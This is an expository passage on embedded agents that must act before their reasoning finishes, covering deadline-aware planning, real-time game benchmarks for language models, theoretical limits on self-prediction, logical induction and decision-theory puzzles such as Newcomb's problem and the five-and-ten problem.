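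Dividing computing time equally among plans does badly because a half-finished plan is worth nothing here, unlike the half-finished answers of an anytime planner. An abstract version of the problem, called (AE)² for "allocating effort when actions expire", gives each unfinished plan a probability distribution over the work it still needs and another over its deadline. The agent has to schedule its computing time to maximize the chance that at least one plan is ready in time. This is a Markov decision process in which each action gives the next unit of computing time to one plan. To keep the problem manageable, researchers assume that the plans' work and deadlines are all independent of each other. That is often wrong, since a traffic jam could delay both the taxi and the bus to the station.

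The 2023 paper also considers agents that start to act before their plan is complete. If both of the traveller's plans begin with going downstairs, he can do that while he decides between them. This is an interim action, like those of the robot on its cart, so the rest of the plan must start from the street. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) continues this line of work, and *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024) applies the approach to robots that must plan their movements as well as their tasks.

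### Language models in worlds that do not pause

*System1-Arena* (2026) notes that most benchmarks for web agents, text games, customer support and coding pause the environment while the model decides, but several recent ones keep it running.

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in three games: crossing a road, Snake, and cooking with a partner. As in the tests by Schneider and colleagues, the game moves on after a fixed number of tokens. A planning agent, which reasons at length about one frozen state and then carries out its plan, scored 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per step and 0.05 with 4,000. In one game of Snake, the planning agent hit a wall because the snake had moved while it was reasoning. A reactive agent, which has to answer within each step, coped with time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the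 games became harder.

Wen and colleagues' system, AgileThinker, runs a slow and a fast model side by side. The fast model receives the latest state and the slow model's unfinished reasoning before it chooses an action. As time pressure increased, AgileThinker's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. Wen and colleagues also ran the games on a real clock, with six minutes per step.

| Game | Reactive agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
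|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a road | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Snake | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Cooking | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

Much stronger models have the same difficulty at ordinary speeds. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 small visual games that they can slow down or pause. In one, the agent has to enter a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. They ran GPT-6 Astra at two levels of reasoning effort and measured how many games it solved.

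| Speed of the game | Low effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused | 58% | 75% |

At the highest effort, the model also solved 17% of the games when they ran 4 times slower and 48% when they ran 16 times slower. A slower game advances less during each second of thought, so the best thinking time should be longer. Consistent with this, extra reasoning raised the solve rate by 15 percentage points in the slowest games and by almost nothing at normal speed. The model failed a quarter of the games even when they were paused, so speed is not the only problem. One of the researchers, who had not seen the games before, solved 9 out of 20 at normal speed.

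When the model could write and run code, it solved 31% of the games at normal speed. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key in the image and clicked it within 200 ms. The model did its slow thinking while writing the script, which ran fast enough to need almost no prediction.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 s per response in their games, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of options in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the games were paused, but when they were running it averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. The highest score, 16.62, went to a model that took 0.82 s, while the fastest model took 0.25 s and scored 7.42.

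Pan and colleagues also let GPT-6.1-sol help Jev between games, when thinking uses no game time. It studied Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused games, and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average rose to 24.19.

Another way to save time is to start thinking before the observation is complete. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes voice assistants that reason while the user is still speaking. According to the paper, this hides the thinking time only if the reasoning finishes before the user stops speaking. On a set of maths problems, the reasoning finished in time in 88% of cases for a small, fast model and 52% for a slower one.

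A model can also learn when to stop thinking. Schneider and colleagues trained one to play while the game was running, starting with 1,600 tokens between updates and gradually reducing the number. They compared it with a model trained on paused games and with one that had to answer within a fixed budget before every update. The table shows how games of Frogger ended on a task none of the models had seen in training.

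| Training | Tokens between updates | Lost by acting too late | Lost by a wrong move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused games | 400 | 50.8% | 0.0% | 49.2% |
| Paused games | 50 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed budget | 400 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Fixed budget | 50 | 0.0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| Running games | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
| Running games | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The fixed budget worked slightly better when time was plentiful. When time was short, it forced the model to act on unfinished reasoning, while the model trained on running games could think longer about a difficult move and risk being late. That model never calculates the value of a computation, because training has already selected a rule for when to stop, based on the results it produced. This training method needs a game whose clock the trainer can slow down at first, and Schneider and colleagues note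 that this isn't possible in the physical world.

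## Can an agent simulate itself while it thinks?

The robot's forecasts of the ball leave out its own thinking. An embedded agent's computer is a physical object in the same room as the ball, so a complete simulation of the next second includes everything the computer does in that second, including simulating the room. An exact simulation therefore contains a simulated computer running its own simulation, which contains another simulated computer, and so on without end.

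How much this regress matters depends on the speed ratio r. Suppose an exact simulator needs ten steps to reproduce one step, so r is 0.1. After 1,000 real steps, the simulated computer has done 100 steps. The computer inside its simulation has done 10, the next one has done 1, and nothing has happened yet at any deeper level. The regress stays finite and fits in ordinary memory.

If r were 10, each level would be ten times as far ahead as the one above it. At any time after the start, infinitely many levels would already have reached the moment of action, and no finite memory could hold them. An agent can therefore simulate itself exactly if the simulation falls behind, but to act in the present it needs a simulation that runs ahead.

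### Why a machine cannot outrun itself

Suppose the robot's computer performs a billion steps per second. To simulate one second of its own work in full, it has to reproduce a billion steps, each of which takes at least one step. The simulation therefore takes at least a second, so r is at most 1 and the robot never catches up. In practice r is below 1, because the simulator also has to look up each instruction and record its effect.

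A second, faster computer that simulates the first doesn't solve the problem. The second computer is also part of the robot, so an exact simulation of the robot has to include it.

The argument has a gap, because a program can sometimes predict a result without reproducing every step. If the computer will spend the next second counting to a billion, anyone can say what number it will reach. Ruling out a general method for running ahead requires showing that such shortcuts don't always exist.

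### An agent that does the opposite

Even an infinitely fast computer cannot correctly predict a robot that does the opposite of what the computer predicts. Suppose the robot's program predicts whether it will reach left or right, then makes it reach the other way. The prediction is wrong whatever method produced it. Someone in the next room can still predict the movement correctly every time, as long as the robot never learns of the prediction.

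In 1950, the philosopher Karl Popper used self-reference to argue that classical physics does not make everything predictable. He concluded that any predictor that is itself a classical machine can't answer some questions about its own future in advance. One reason, as summarised in *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013), is that paradoxes like Gödel's can prevent a system from predicting its own behaviour. Gödel constructed a mathematical statement that in effect asserts its own unprovability. Another reason is that the machine needs an up-to-date description of itself, and taking in that description changes the machine. Popper called this a kind of indeterminism, although the machine follows deterministic laws.

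In 1960, Donald MacKay published an argument about a person whose brain is fully deterministic. He assumed that any change in what she believes is also a change in her brain. A scientist who knows the state of her brain can predict her choice, but if he tells her the prediction and she believes it, her brain is no longer in the state he used to make it. The scientist might find a prediction that would come true if she believed it. Even then, she would not be mistaken to reject it, because it assumes that she believes it and may be false if she doesn't. MacKay concluded that she never has to accept a prediction of her choice in order to be right. He did not deny that the scientist can predict her choice correctly if he doesn't tell her the prediction.

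A forecast can sometimes allow for its own effects. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, rejects an earlier informal claim to the contrary, pointing out that adaptive control theory and Bellman's equations already deal with such effects. With these methods, an agent chooses its current actions while allowing for what it will learn later.

### Wolpert's limits on inference

In *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, David Wolpert proves that two powerful computers in the same universe cannot both reliably predict the future of every system before it happens. This result does not depend on how the computers make their predictions. As a simple illustration, if computer A has to predict B's answer and B has to give the opposite of A's answer, they can't both succeed.

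The result holds even for infinitely fast computers that are more powerful than any Turing machine, and it does not rely on chaos or quantum mechanics. It also holds if someone gives a computer the correct prediction at the start.

*Physical limits of inference* needs only one device. Let U be the set of all histories the universe could have. A device consists of two functions on U. For a history u, X(u) is how someone sets the device up, and Y(u) is its final answer, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for each possible value γ, there is a setup x such that

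Y(u) = +1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ, in every history with X(u) = x

No device can infer every yes-or-no quantity. For example, a device cannot infer the opposite of its own answer, Γ(u) = −Y(u). To do so, it would need a setup for which Y(u) = −Y(u), which neither +1 nor −1 satisfies.

The same question can be put in terms of physics. Suppose the device answers a yes-or-no question at 11:00, and take all the states the universe could be in at that moment if the answer is yes. The laws of physics carry these states forward to a set of states at noon. The question is whether the universe will be outside that set at noon. If the device answers yes, the universe will be inside the set, and if it answers no, the universe will be outside, so either answer is wrong.

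Wolpert concludes that, in a limited sense, Laplace was wrong to claim that someone with enough knowledge of the present could predict the future without error. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) describes a possible way out, in which Laplace builds a second predictor to answer the question that defeats the first, and an overseer to choose between them. This fails because the predictors and overseer together count as a single device, which also has a question it cannot answer.

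The theorem still allows a great deal of successful prediction. Wolpert shows that for any single quantity with at least two possible values, some device can infer it. Every device has quantities it cannot infer, but the theorem does not imply that the position of a rolling ball is one of them for the robot.

### Lloyd's time limit

Seth Lloyd uses the same kind of argument to deal with shortcuts. He considers only yes-or-no decisions, and assumes that a decision is a physical process and that a Turing machine, possibly with random or quantum steps, can simulate the laws of physics. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Lloyd concludes from this that no general method can tell whether a decider will reach a decision.

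Real agents have deadlines, so he then counts it as a no if a decider hasn't answered after a certain number of steps. A general predictor can now always find the answer by waiting until the decider reaches this limit, but it can't always find the answer within the same number of steps.

To see why, number the deciders and the problems. The table shows the answers of three imaginary deciders.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
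|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Decider 3 | no | yes | **no** |

Suppose a predictor can work out any entry within the time limit. A new decider could use it to look up the bold entries and give the opposite answers, which are no, no and yes for the three problems. It would differ from decider 1 on problem 1, from decider 2 on problem 2, and so on. But since it also answers within the limit, it has its own number, say 50. On problem 50 it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, so no such predictor can exist. Lloyd expresses this mathematically by letting f(d, k) be decider d's answer to problem k and defining g(k) as the opposite of f(k, k). If g is itself a decider, then g(g) must equal both f(g, g) and its opposite.

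Any general method for predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than the deciders do. The same holds for a decider that answers questions about itself. In Lloyd's summary, it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself".

That summary is stronger than the proof, which concerns the worst case. Some decisions are easy to predict, and Lloyd gives an example. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order because she remembered his earlier orders, so she did not need to simulate his deliberation.

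### Ismael's interference

*Stepping down from mere appearance* (Shrapnel, Evans and Milburn, 2023) explains the philosopher Jenann Ismael's account of what it is like to represent a world that includes one's own activity. An embedded agent has to model its surroundings and its own effects on them at the same time. Ismael calls the resulting difficulty "interference", and says it becomes harder to "quarantine the effects" of the agent's activity as the parts of its world become more connected.

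Ismael assumes that an agent's act of representing the world is also an event in that world. She concludes that interference limits what the agent can truthfully represent, but not what it can physically do. The agent's picture of the world is therefore incomplete, and she thinks this is why the future seems open to it.

Shrapnel and colleagues describe a toy model of a machine that acts, predicts what its sensors will register, and adjusts itself when the prediction is wrong. They argue that because the machine learns about the world through its own actions, what it learns always carries a trace of itself. The model illustrates this claim but does not prove it, and the trace need not make a particular forecast inaccurate. Ismael's point about connections suggests that a robot could predict the ball well if its thinking had little effect on the rest of the room.

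### What a program can do with its own code

It may seem that a program can't even contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to contain another description, and so on. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that this is a mistake. For any computable procedure F that takes a program's code and an input, there is a program e such that, for every input x,

e(x) = F(e, x)

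In other words, one can write F as if the program had access to its own code, and such a program exists.

The trick is to let the program rebuild its code instead of storing all of it. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (2017) explains it with a program that prints itself and has two halves, Alice and Bob. Alice contains Bob's code and prints it. Bob takes what Alice has printed, works out which program would print exactly that, and so obtains Alice's code. He then prints both halves. An instruction in English can do the same:

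Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes down the whole of it.

Having its own code does not make the program any faster. Suppose F runs the program e on the input x and returns the opposite of the result. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program written to predict its own output in this way and return the opposite. It never gives an answer, because it starts a simulation of itself, which starts another, and none of them finishes.

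With a time limit added, the program simulates itself for a million steps. If the simulated copy has chosen left or right by then, the program chooses the other direction. Otherwise it chooses left. The copy can't have chosen by then, because it must first simulate its own copy for a million steps. So the program always chooses left, shortly after it stops the simulation. Doubling the limit would not help, because the copy would also need twice as long.

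### Wolpert's self-simulating universe

More recently, *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) used Kleene's theorem to prove that a computer can simulate the whole universe, including itself, exactly. Wolpert considers universes that change deterministically in discrete steps and consist of a computer, whose memory can grow as needed, and its surroundings, which have finitely many possible states. He assumes that a Turing machine could compute how the universe changes, and that the computer in it can run any program on data it reads from its surroundings. He does not claim that our universe meets these conditions.

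Let g(t, w, n) be the state of the whole universe at time t if the surroundings start in state w and the computer starts with program n. Kleene's theorem then provides a program n* whose output, for any w, is

g(t, w, n*)

The output describes the state of everything at time t, including the computer running n*. Each t has a different program, which another program can construct. Self-simulation therefore does not need infinitely many nested computers.

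However, Wolpert also proves that the simulation always finishes after the time it describes. Suppose it had finished by time t, the time it describes. In his definition, a computer that has finished contains only its output, so its state at time t would be the output. But the output has to describe both the computer and its surroundings at time t. A 1,000-bit output would need 1,000 bits to describe the computer and at least one more to describe the surroundings, which is impossible. The proof does not depend on the computer's speed, so a faster processor would not help.

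Some self-simulations are much less impressive than they sound. In one of Wolpert's examples, the computer reads the state of its surroundings at the start and then only counts until time t. Its own state at time t is easy to work out because it was only counting. Afterwards it computes the state of the surroundings at time t from its starting data and writes both states down. Wolpert calls this a mild kind of cheating. He also describes a version that never idles. It records the state of the universe at one time, finishes the record a little later, and then starts recording the state at that later time, so it is always behind.

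A late record does not help the robot choose an action. But the counting computer shows how an agent can know its own state without reproducing its steps, by committing in advance to behaviour that is easy to describe.

### Simulating the effects of thinking

To catch up with the present, the robot needs to predict where the ball will be when it acts. It doesn't need to predict its own thoughts, except where they change something outside its computer. Nor does it need to predict its choice, because the choice takes effect only when the simulated interval ends. The robot that does the opposite of its own forecast is therefore not a problem here, as long as nobody acts on the choice before then.

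Let x[t] be the state of the world outside the computer, a[t] the interim action and c[t] everything else that leaves the computer, such as heat, noise and messages. The outside world then follows a rule

x[t+1] = F(x[t], a[t], c[t])

Under this rule, the computer's internal state affects the outside world only through a[t] and c[t]. If the interim actions are fixed and c[t] is the same whatever the robot thinks about, the robot can predict x exactly without simulating its own reasoning.

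For such a robot, a self-model could be as simple as "draws 300 W for 2 s and sends nothing". The computer then releases 600 J of heat. A room with 50 m³ of air contains about 60 kg of it, and each kilogram takes about 1,000 J to warm by 1 °C, so the air warms by at most about 0.01 °C. If the power were 250 or 350 W instead, the warming would change by less than 0.002 °C, too little to noticeably affect a rolling ball. An exact simulation of a computer running a billion steps per second would have to reproduce two billion steps to cover the same two seconds.

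The self-model does need to get the length of the thinking right. If the robot might think for 2 s or for 3 s, the ball could be in either of two places when it acts. The robot can avoid this uncertainty by deciding when to act before it starts thinking and using an anytime planner.

Ruthenis's *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors* leaves open which simplifications are safe. But the robot's model of itself is detailed enough if any two lines of thought that fit it would leave the outside world in nearly the same state at the moment of action. How close the two states must be depends on the task. For catching a ball, a difference of a few millimetres may not matter.

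### When the content of thoughts matters

The simple self-model fails this test when someone watches the computation. Suppose the robot's screen shows the grasp it currently favours, and a helper responds immediately by moving the left cup out of the way if the grasp is from the left, and the right cup otherwise. The computer may draw 300 W in both cases, but the robot has to know what it will display to know which cup will be gone.

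Switching off the screen solves the problem only if nobody can observe the computation in other ways. Cryptographers have recovered secret keys from small changes in a chip's power consumption. A model that gives only the average power is good enough for predicting the air temperature, but it omits these variations. Whether the model is adequate therefore depends on what others in the room can measure.

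Copies are harder to deal with because they don't need to observe anything. Suppose a second robot runs the same program and receives the same picture of two balls, but has a computer twice as fast. The faster robot picks up a ball after 1 s, and the slower one picks up the other ball after 2 s. The slower robot needs to know which ball the faster one will take, but that depends on the result of a computation it is still running itself. It can still correctly describe itself as drawing 300 W and sending nothing, but it can't predict the other robot's choice from that description.

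Demski and Garrabrant note in *Embedded Agency* that a large enough environment might contain other copies of the agent, in which case the agent would no longer have well-defined input and output channels. The two robots have this problem because the program's output reaches the table through the faster robot's arm before the slower robot has moved.

The slower robot and the robot with the screen could both simulate the world once for each possible result of their own computation, then weight the outcomes by probability. This takes only two simulations when there are two possible results, but the robot needs a probability for each result before it has finished computing.

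### Estimating a computation before it finishes

Standard probability theory does not supply such numbers. It assigns probability 1 to whatever follows logically from what the agent knows, and the result of a deterministic program follows logically from its code and input. A robot that knows its own program and input should therefore already be certain of the answer. *Embedded Agency* lists this problem, called logical uncertainty, as an open problem.

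*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, proposes a standard for probabilities of this kind and an algorithm that meets it. The algorithm treats probabilities as market prices. Each day, it sets a price between 0 and 1 for every mathematical statement, including statements about what programs will output. A share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false. A separate process slowly publishes proofs, which settle more and more of the statements.

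The traders in this market are all the betting strategies that can be carried out by a program whose running time grows at most polynomially with the day number. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The prices meet the standard if no trader can exploit them.

For example, suppose the robot's planner is given one problem a day and chooses left 70% of the time, and no fast program can find a pattern in the choices. If the price of "the planner will choose left today" stayed at 0.5, a trader could buy one share every day and gain 0.2 per share on average, or about 200 after 1,000 days. To prevent this, the price has to approach 0.7. The robot's beliefs about the choices are then calibrated, meaning they are right about as often as their probabilities suggest, even if the planner takes far longer than a day to finish.

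To find its prices, the algorithm gives each trader a limited budget and combines all their bets into those of a single trader. If this combined trader would buy a share at 0.6 and sell it at 0.8, and its demand changes smoothly with the price, it will do neither at some price in between. The algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit, however the open statements turn out. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist for all statements at once.

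The method also handles statements about its own prices. Take a statement that is true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. If the price were clearly lower, the statement would be true and traders would profit by buying. If it were clearly higher, the statement would be false and they would profit by selling. Over time, the price of such statements approaches 0.5. Similarly, a forecast of 50% for each direction gives the robot that does the opposite of its forecast no definite prediction to contradict. Reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the oracles themselves, also avoid the paradox by answering some questions at random.

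All of these guarantees hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices that meet the standard still meet it after changes on any finite number of days, so the prices for the first million days could be random. A robot with two seconds to act therefore can't use the guarantees to judge how good its current probability is. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use, so a robot that ran it to predict its planner would usually do better to let the planner finish.

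A robot with a deadline can instead predict its next choice from its past ones, as Lloyd's wife did. If its planner chose left in 70 of its last 100 decisions, the robot can estimate a 0.7 probability that it will choose left next. If those decisions were independent, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. The robot can look up this estimate almost instantly, but it is reliable only if the new problem resembles the old ones and the robot does not change its choice because of the forecast.

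## Choosing when the present depends on the choice

A robot that expects to grasp from the left with probability 0.7 can use that number to forecast the world, but it can choose badly if it then uses the forecast to pick its grasp. Suppose the helper watches the robot's screen and always clears the cup from the side the robot picks. If the robot weights the two outcomes by its estimate, it forecasts a 70% chance that the left side will be clear and a 30% chance that the right side will be. Suppose also that a grasp succeeds 80% of the time from a clear left side, 90% of the time from a clear right side, and never when a cup is in the way. The robot then calculates a 56% chance of success for the left grasp and 27% for the right, so it reaches from the left. This is the worse choice, because the helper would have cleared either side, and the right grasp would have succeeded 90% of the time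 instead of 80%.

Forward simulation, as Ruthenis describes it, settles the state first and chooses the action second. This order is safe if the state x at the moment of action has the same probabilities whichever action a the agent is going to choose:

P(x | a) = P(x) for every a

The rolling ball meets this condition but the cups don't, so the robot has to simulate grasping each cup separately and compare the results without weighting them by how likely it is to choose each grasp.

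The helper's case is uncontroversial because the robot's choice causes a cup to move. Decision theorists disagree about cases in which the state is linked to the choice but not caused by it.

### Newcomb's problem with a clock

At 0 s, an agent sees a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, which is empty. At 5 s, a predictor simulates the agent and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box. At 10 s, the agent takes either the opaque box or both boxes. Whichever it chooses, the prediction has a 99% chance of being correct. This is a timed version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The predictor can work out the agent's choice before the agent does because it is a separate, faster machine and doesn't tell the agent the result.

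| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that takes only the opaque box gets 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. An agent that takes both gets 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Yet in each column of the table, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

To simulate forward from 0 s, the agent needs to know what the opaque box will hold at 10 s. That depends on what the predictor finds at 5 s, which depends on a choice the agent hasn't made yet. Suppose the agent estimates from past games that it will take only the opaque box with probability 0.7. The box is then full with probability 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696. The agent therefore expects $696,000 from the opaque box and $697,000 from both, so it takes both. If it revises its estimate to match this plan, the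 chance of a full box drops to 0.01, but taking both still looks $1,000 better. Every other starting estimate leads to the same choice. An agent that estimates the box's contents before choosing therefore always takes both boxes and averages $11,000.

### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes decision theories as different ways of editing a world-model. For each action, the agent edits the model to show what the world would be like if it took that action, then picks the action with the best result. The theories differ in what else they change in the model along with the action. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two established theories with their own, which they advocate.

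| Theory | What changes with the imagined choice | What stays fixed | Choice at 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | the action and whatever it causes | the predictor's simulation and the contents of the box | both boxes |
| Evidential | everything the action is evidence about, including the box | what the agent has observed | opaque box only |
| Functional | the output of the agent's decision procedure, wherever something computes it | everything that doesn't depend on that output | opaque box only |

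An agent that follows causal decision theory can use ordinary forward simulation, running one simulation up to 10 s and then splitting it into one branch for each action. The best argument for this method is that the box is already full or empty at 10 s, and the agent's action can't change that. A friend who could see inside would advise the agent to take both boxes, whatever the friend saw. Agents that take one box end up richer, but a causal decision theorist can answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational agent isn't at fault for being in a situation where rational agents get less.

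Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such situations can exist. A predictor might pay only those agents that always choose the alphabetically first option, and nobody would conclude that this is a good way to choose. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, however the agent decides, and any agent can take just one box.

Causal decision theory's advice also changes over time. At 3 s, a causal agent would pay up to $979,000 for a device that forces it to take only the opaque box, because the device would cause the predictor to expect this. At 7 s, it would refuse the same device even for free. Some causal decision theorists accept this inconsistency as rational. Yudkowsky and Soares see it as a sign that the theory is wrong, since an agent following it would want to stop before the next such problem.

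An agent that follows evidential decision theory simulates whole histories, including its own choice, and groups them by what it chose. The opaque box is full in about 99% of the histories in which the agent takes only that box, and in about 1% of those in which it takes both. The agent compares the average result in each group and takes only the opaque box. One argument for this choice is that an onlooker who saw the agent reach for only the opaque box would bet heavily that it was full, and it would be strange for the agent to be more pessimistic than the onlooker. Taking one box has the higher average even if the predictor is barely better than chance, as long as it is right more than 50.05% of the time.

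The standard objection uses an imaginary world in which smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion in some people's arteries makes them love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, which only 1% of people without the lesion get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion. Smokers then get cancer 89.2% of the time and non-smokers 10.8% of the time, so sorting histories by choice gives smoking an average value of $109,000 and refraining $892,000. The evidential agent gives up smoking, although this does nothing to prevent cancer.

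Evidential decision theorists reply that an agent's craving for a cigarette already gives it most of the evidence about the lesion that smoking would. Once the agent takes the craving into account, whether it smokes is no further evidence, so it may as well smoke. But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, an agent following a version of evidential decision theory that relies on this reasoning also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

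Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, the agent takes one box and smokes. They compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other almost certainly does too, although neither affects the other. Likewise, the agent treats its decision as the output of a function that the predictor also computed at 5 s. So its simulation has to split at 5 s, when the function's output first makes a difference, instead of at 10 s. In the branch where the output is "one box", the box is full with probability 0.99. The lesion doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision, so the chance of cancer is the same in both branches and the agent smokes.

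The best argument for this theory is that its followers get more money on average, even in a variant where causal and evidential agents both do badly. Suppose both boxes are clear, and the predictor puts in the million if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing that both are full. A causal agent that sees the million takes both boxes. So does an evidential agent, because its choice can't be evidence about something it has already seen. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves out the million. A functional agent would leave the $1,000, so it usually finds the million.

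Taking a last look before acting helped the robot catch the ball, but it would harm an evidential agent here. Yudkowsky and Soares note that such an agent would pay for a blindfold. Blindfolded, it would take only one box, and the predictor would usually fill that box. But a causal decision theorist can object that an agent looking at a million dollars and another $1,000 gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind. The dispute is partly about whether to judge the act by what it adds at 10 s or by how agents that act this way usually fare.

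Functional decision theory also lacks a satisfactory account of how to reason about a program giving an output other than its actual one. A deterministic program has only one possible output for a given input, so imagining a different one is like imagining that 6,288 + 1,048 is something other than 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap the theory's main drawback, but they think the difficulty is technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions.

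The agent also has to recognise what depends on its decision procedure. In the timed problem this is easy, because the predictor runs a simulation. But a predictor could instead read the maker's name on the robot, having noticed that 99% of one maker's robots take one box and 99% of another's take both. The name is more like the lesion than the calculator, because it doesn't change with the robot's decision. A functional agent that knew this would take both boxes, even though this predictor's record is as good as that of the one that runs a simulation.

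### How an agent can prove itself into taking $5

An agent that reasons about its own output as it would any other fact about the world can choose wrongly even between a $5 note and a $10 note. *Embedded Agency* describes the five-and-ten problem, in which the agent knows both its own code and the program that determines its payment. That program pays $5 if the agent takes the $5 note and $10 if it takes the $10 note.

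The agent spends some time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. For an agent that takes the $5, "if I take $10, I get $0" is therefore true, and so is "if I take $10, I get a million". Let S be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The argument then goes as follows:

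1. Suppose there is a proof of S that the agent can find in the time it has.
2. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. If S has such a proof, then S is true. The agent can prove this from its own code.
5. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. So a proof of S exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.

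*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help, because the proof contains no logical mistake for the agent to find. Experience doesn't help either, since the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it would have got.

The result depends partly on the agent's lopsided rule, which makes $10 the default. An agent that searches for proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first it finds takes the $10 here, because it can easily prove that each note is worth its face value. But if the payment program is harder to analyse, the shortest proof may be spurious.

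Reasoning with probabilities instead of proofs leads to a similar problem. To work out the expected result of an action, an evidential agent divides by the probability that it takes the action. If it is certain that it won't take the action, it gets 0/0. It takes the $10 in none of its simulated histories, so it has no results to average.

Giving an action a small probability lets the agent calculate its expected outcome, but the answer can still be unreasonable. Suppose a robot is nearly certain that it will take the left path, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged robot would probably have an accident, so the robot expects the right path to end badly and goes left, even if the right path is better.

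*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* finds the same weakness in agents that use the betting-market probabilities of logical induction. A trader can bet that an action would turn out badly, and if the agent then avoids the action, the trader loses no money. One attempted fix is to have the agent occasionally take each action at random, so that it learns what each one does. This often works, but *Embedded Agency* gives an example where it misleads the agent. Someone applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read the applicant's intentions. Experiments suggest that stealing is profitable, because an unpredictable, one-off theft might go unpunished, but someone who planned to steal would never get the job.

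### Stopping the simulation before the choice

The five-and-ten agent goes wrong because its reasoning continues past the point of choice, and a forward simulation could fail in the same way. Suppose the agent chooses at 10 s, but its simulation continues to 11 s and shows it holding the $5. If the agent then asks what would happen in that history if it took the $10, its premise contradicts the history, so any answer follows logically.

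A simple fix is to stop the simulation just before 10 s and insert each candidate action in turn. The payment program returns 5 if the inserted action is taking the $5 and 10 if it is taking the $10, so the agent takes the $10. The agent doesn't need to know which note it will take, so a proof about its own choice doesn't affect the comparison.

The online essay *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* builds this repair into the agent's program. The agent numbers its decisions. At decision 50, for example, it considers one copy of itself for each possible action. Each copy is identical to the original except that it immediately takes its assigned action on reaching decision 50. If the agent can prove that one of the copies does best, it takes that copy's action. The essay traces the original error to a hidden rule, "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". The copies don't use that rule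 at decision 50 because their action there is already fixed.

This works well for the two notes, where the agent's choice enters the world in one place. In Newcomb's problem, the agent also has to decide where to make the substitution. If it changes only its own action at 10 s, the predictor's earlier simulation stays the same, and the agent takes both boxes, as a causal agent would. If it also changes the simulation at 5 s, it takes one box, as a functional agent would. With the essay's copies, the result depends on whether the predictor examines the altered copy or the original program. The repair prevents spurious proofs but doesn't settle the dispute between the decision theories.

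It also assumes that the agent can find itself in its world-model. *Embedded Agency* points out that someone who describes a decision problem and then tries out different agents in it has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and that making this division is most of the problem. An embedded agent can't observe the division from inside the world. The designer of a robot arm can usually identify where a command leaves the planner, but an agent whose program also runs elsewhere has no single such place.

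### Whether a deliberating agent can predict its choice

Stopping the simulation at the point of choice doesn't settle whether the agent may assign a probability to what it will choose. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that an agent shouldn't assign probabilities to options while it is choosing between them. It may still predict what others will do, and Levi also allows it to predict its own later choices.

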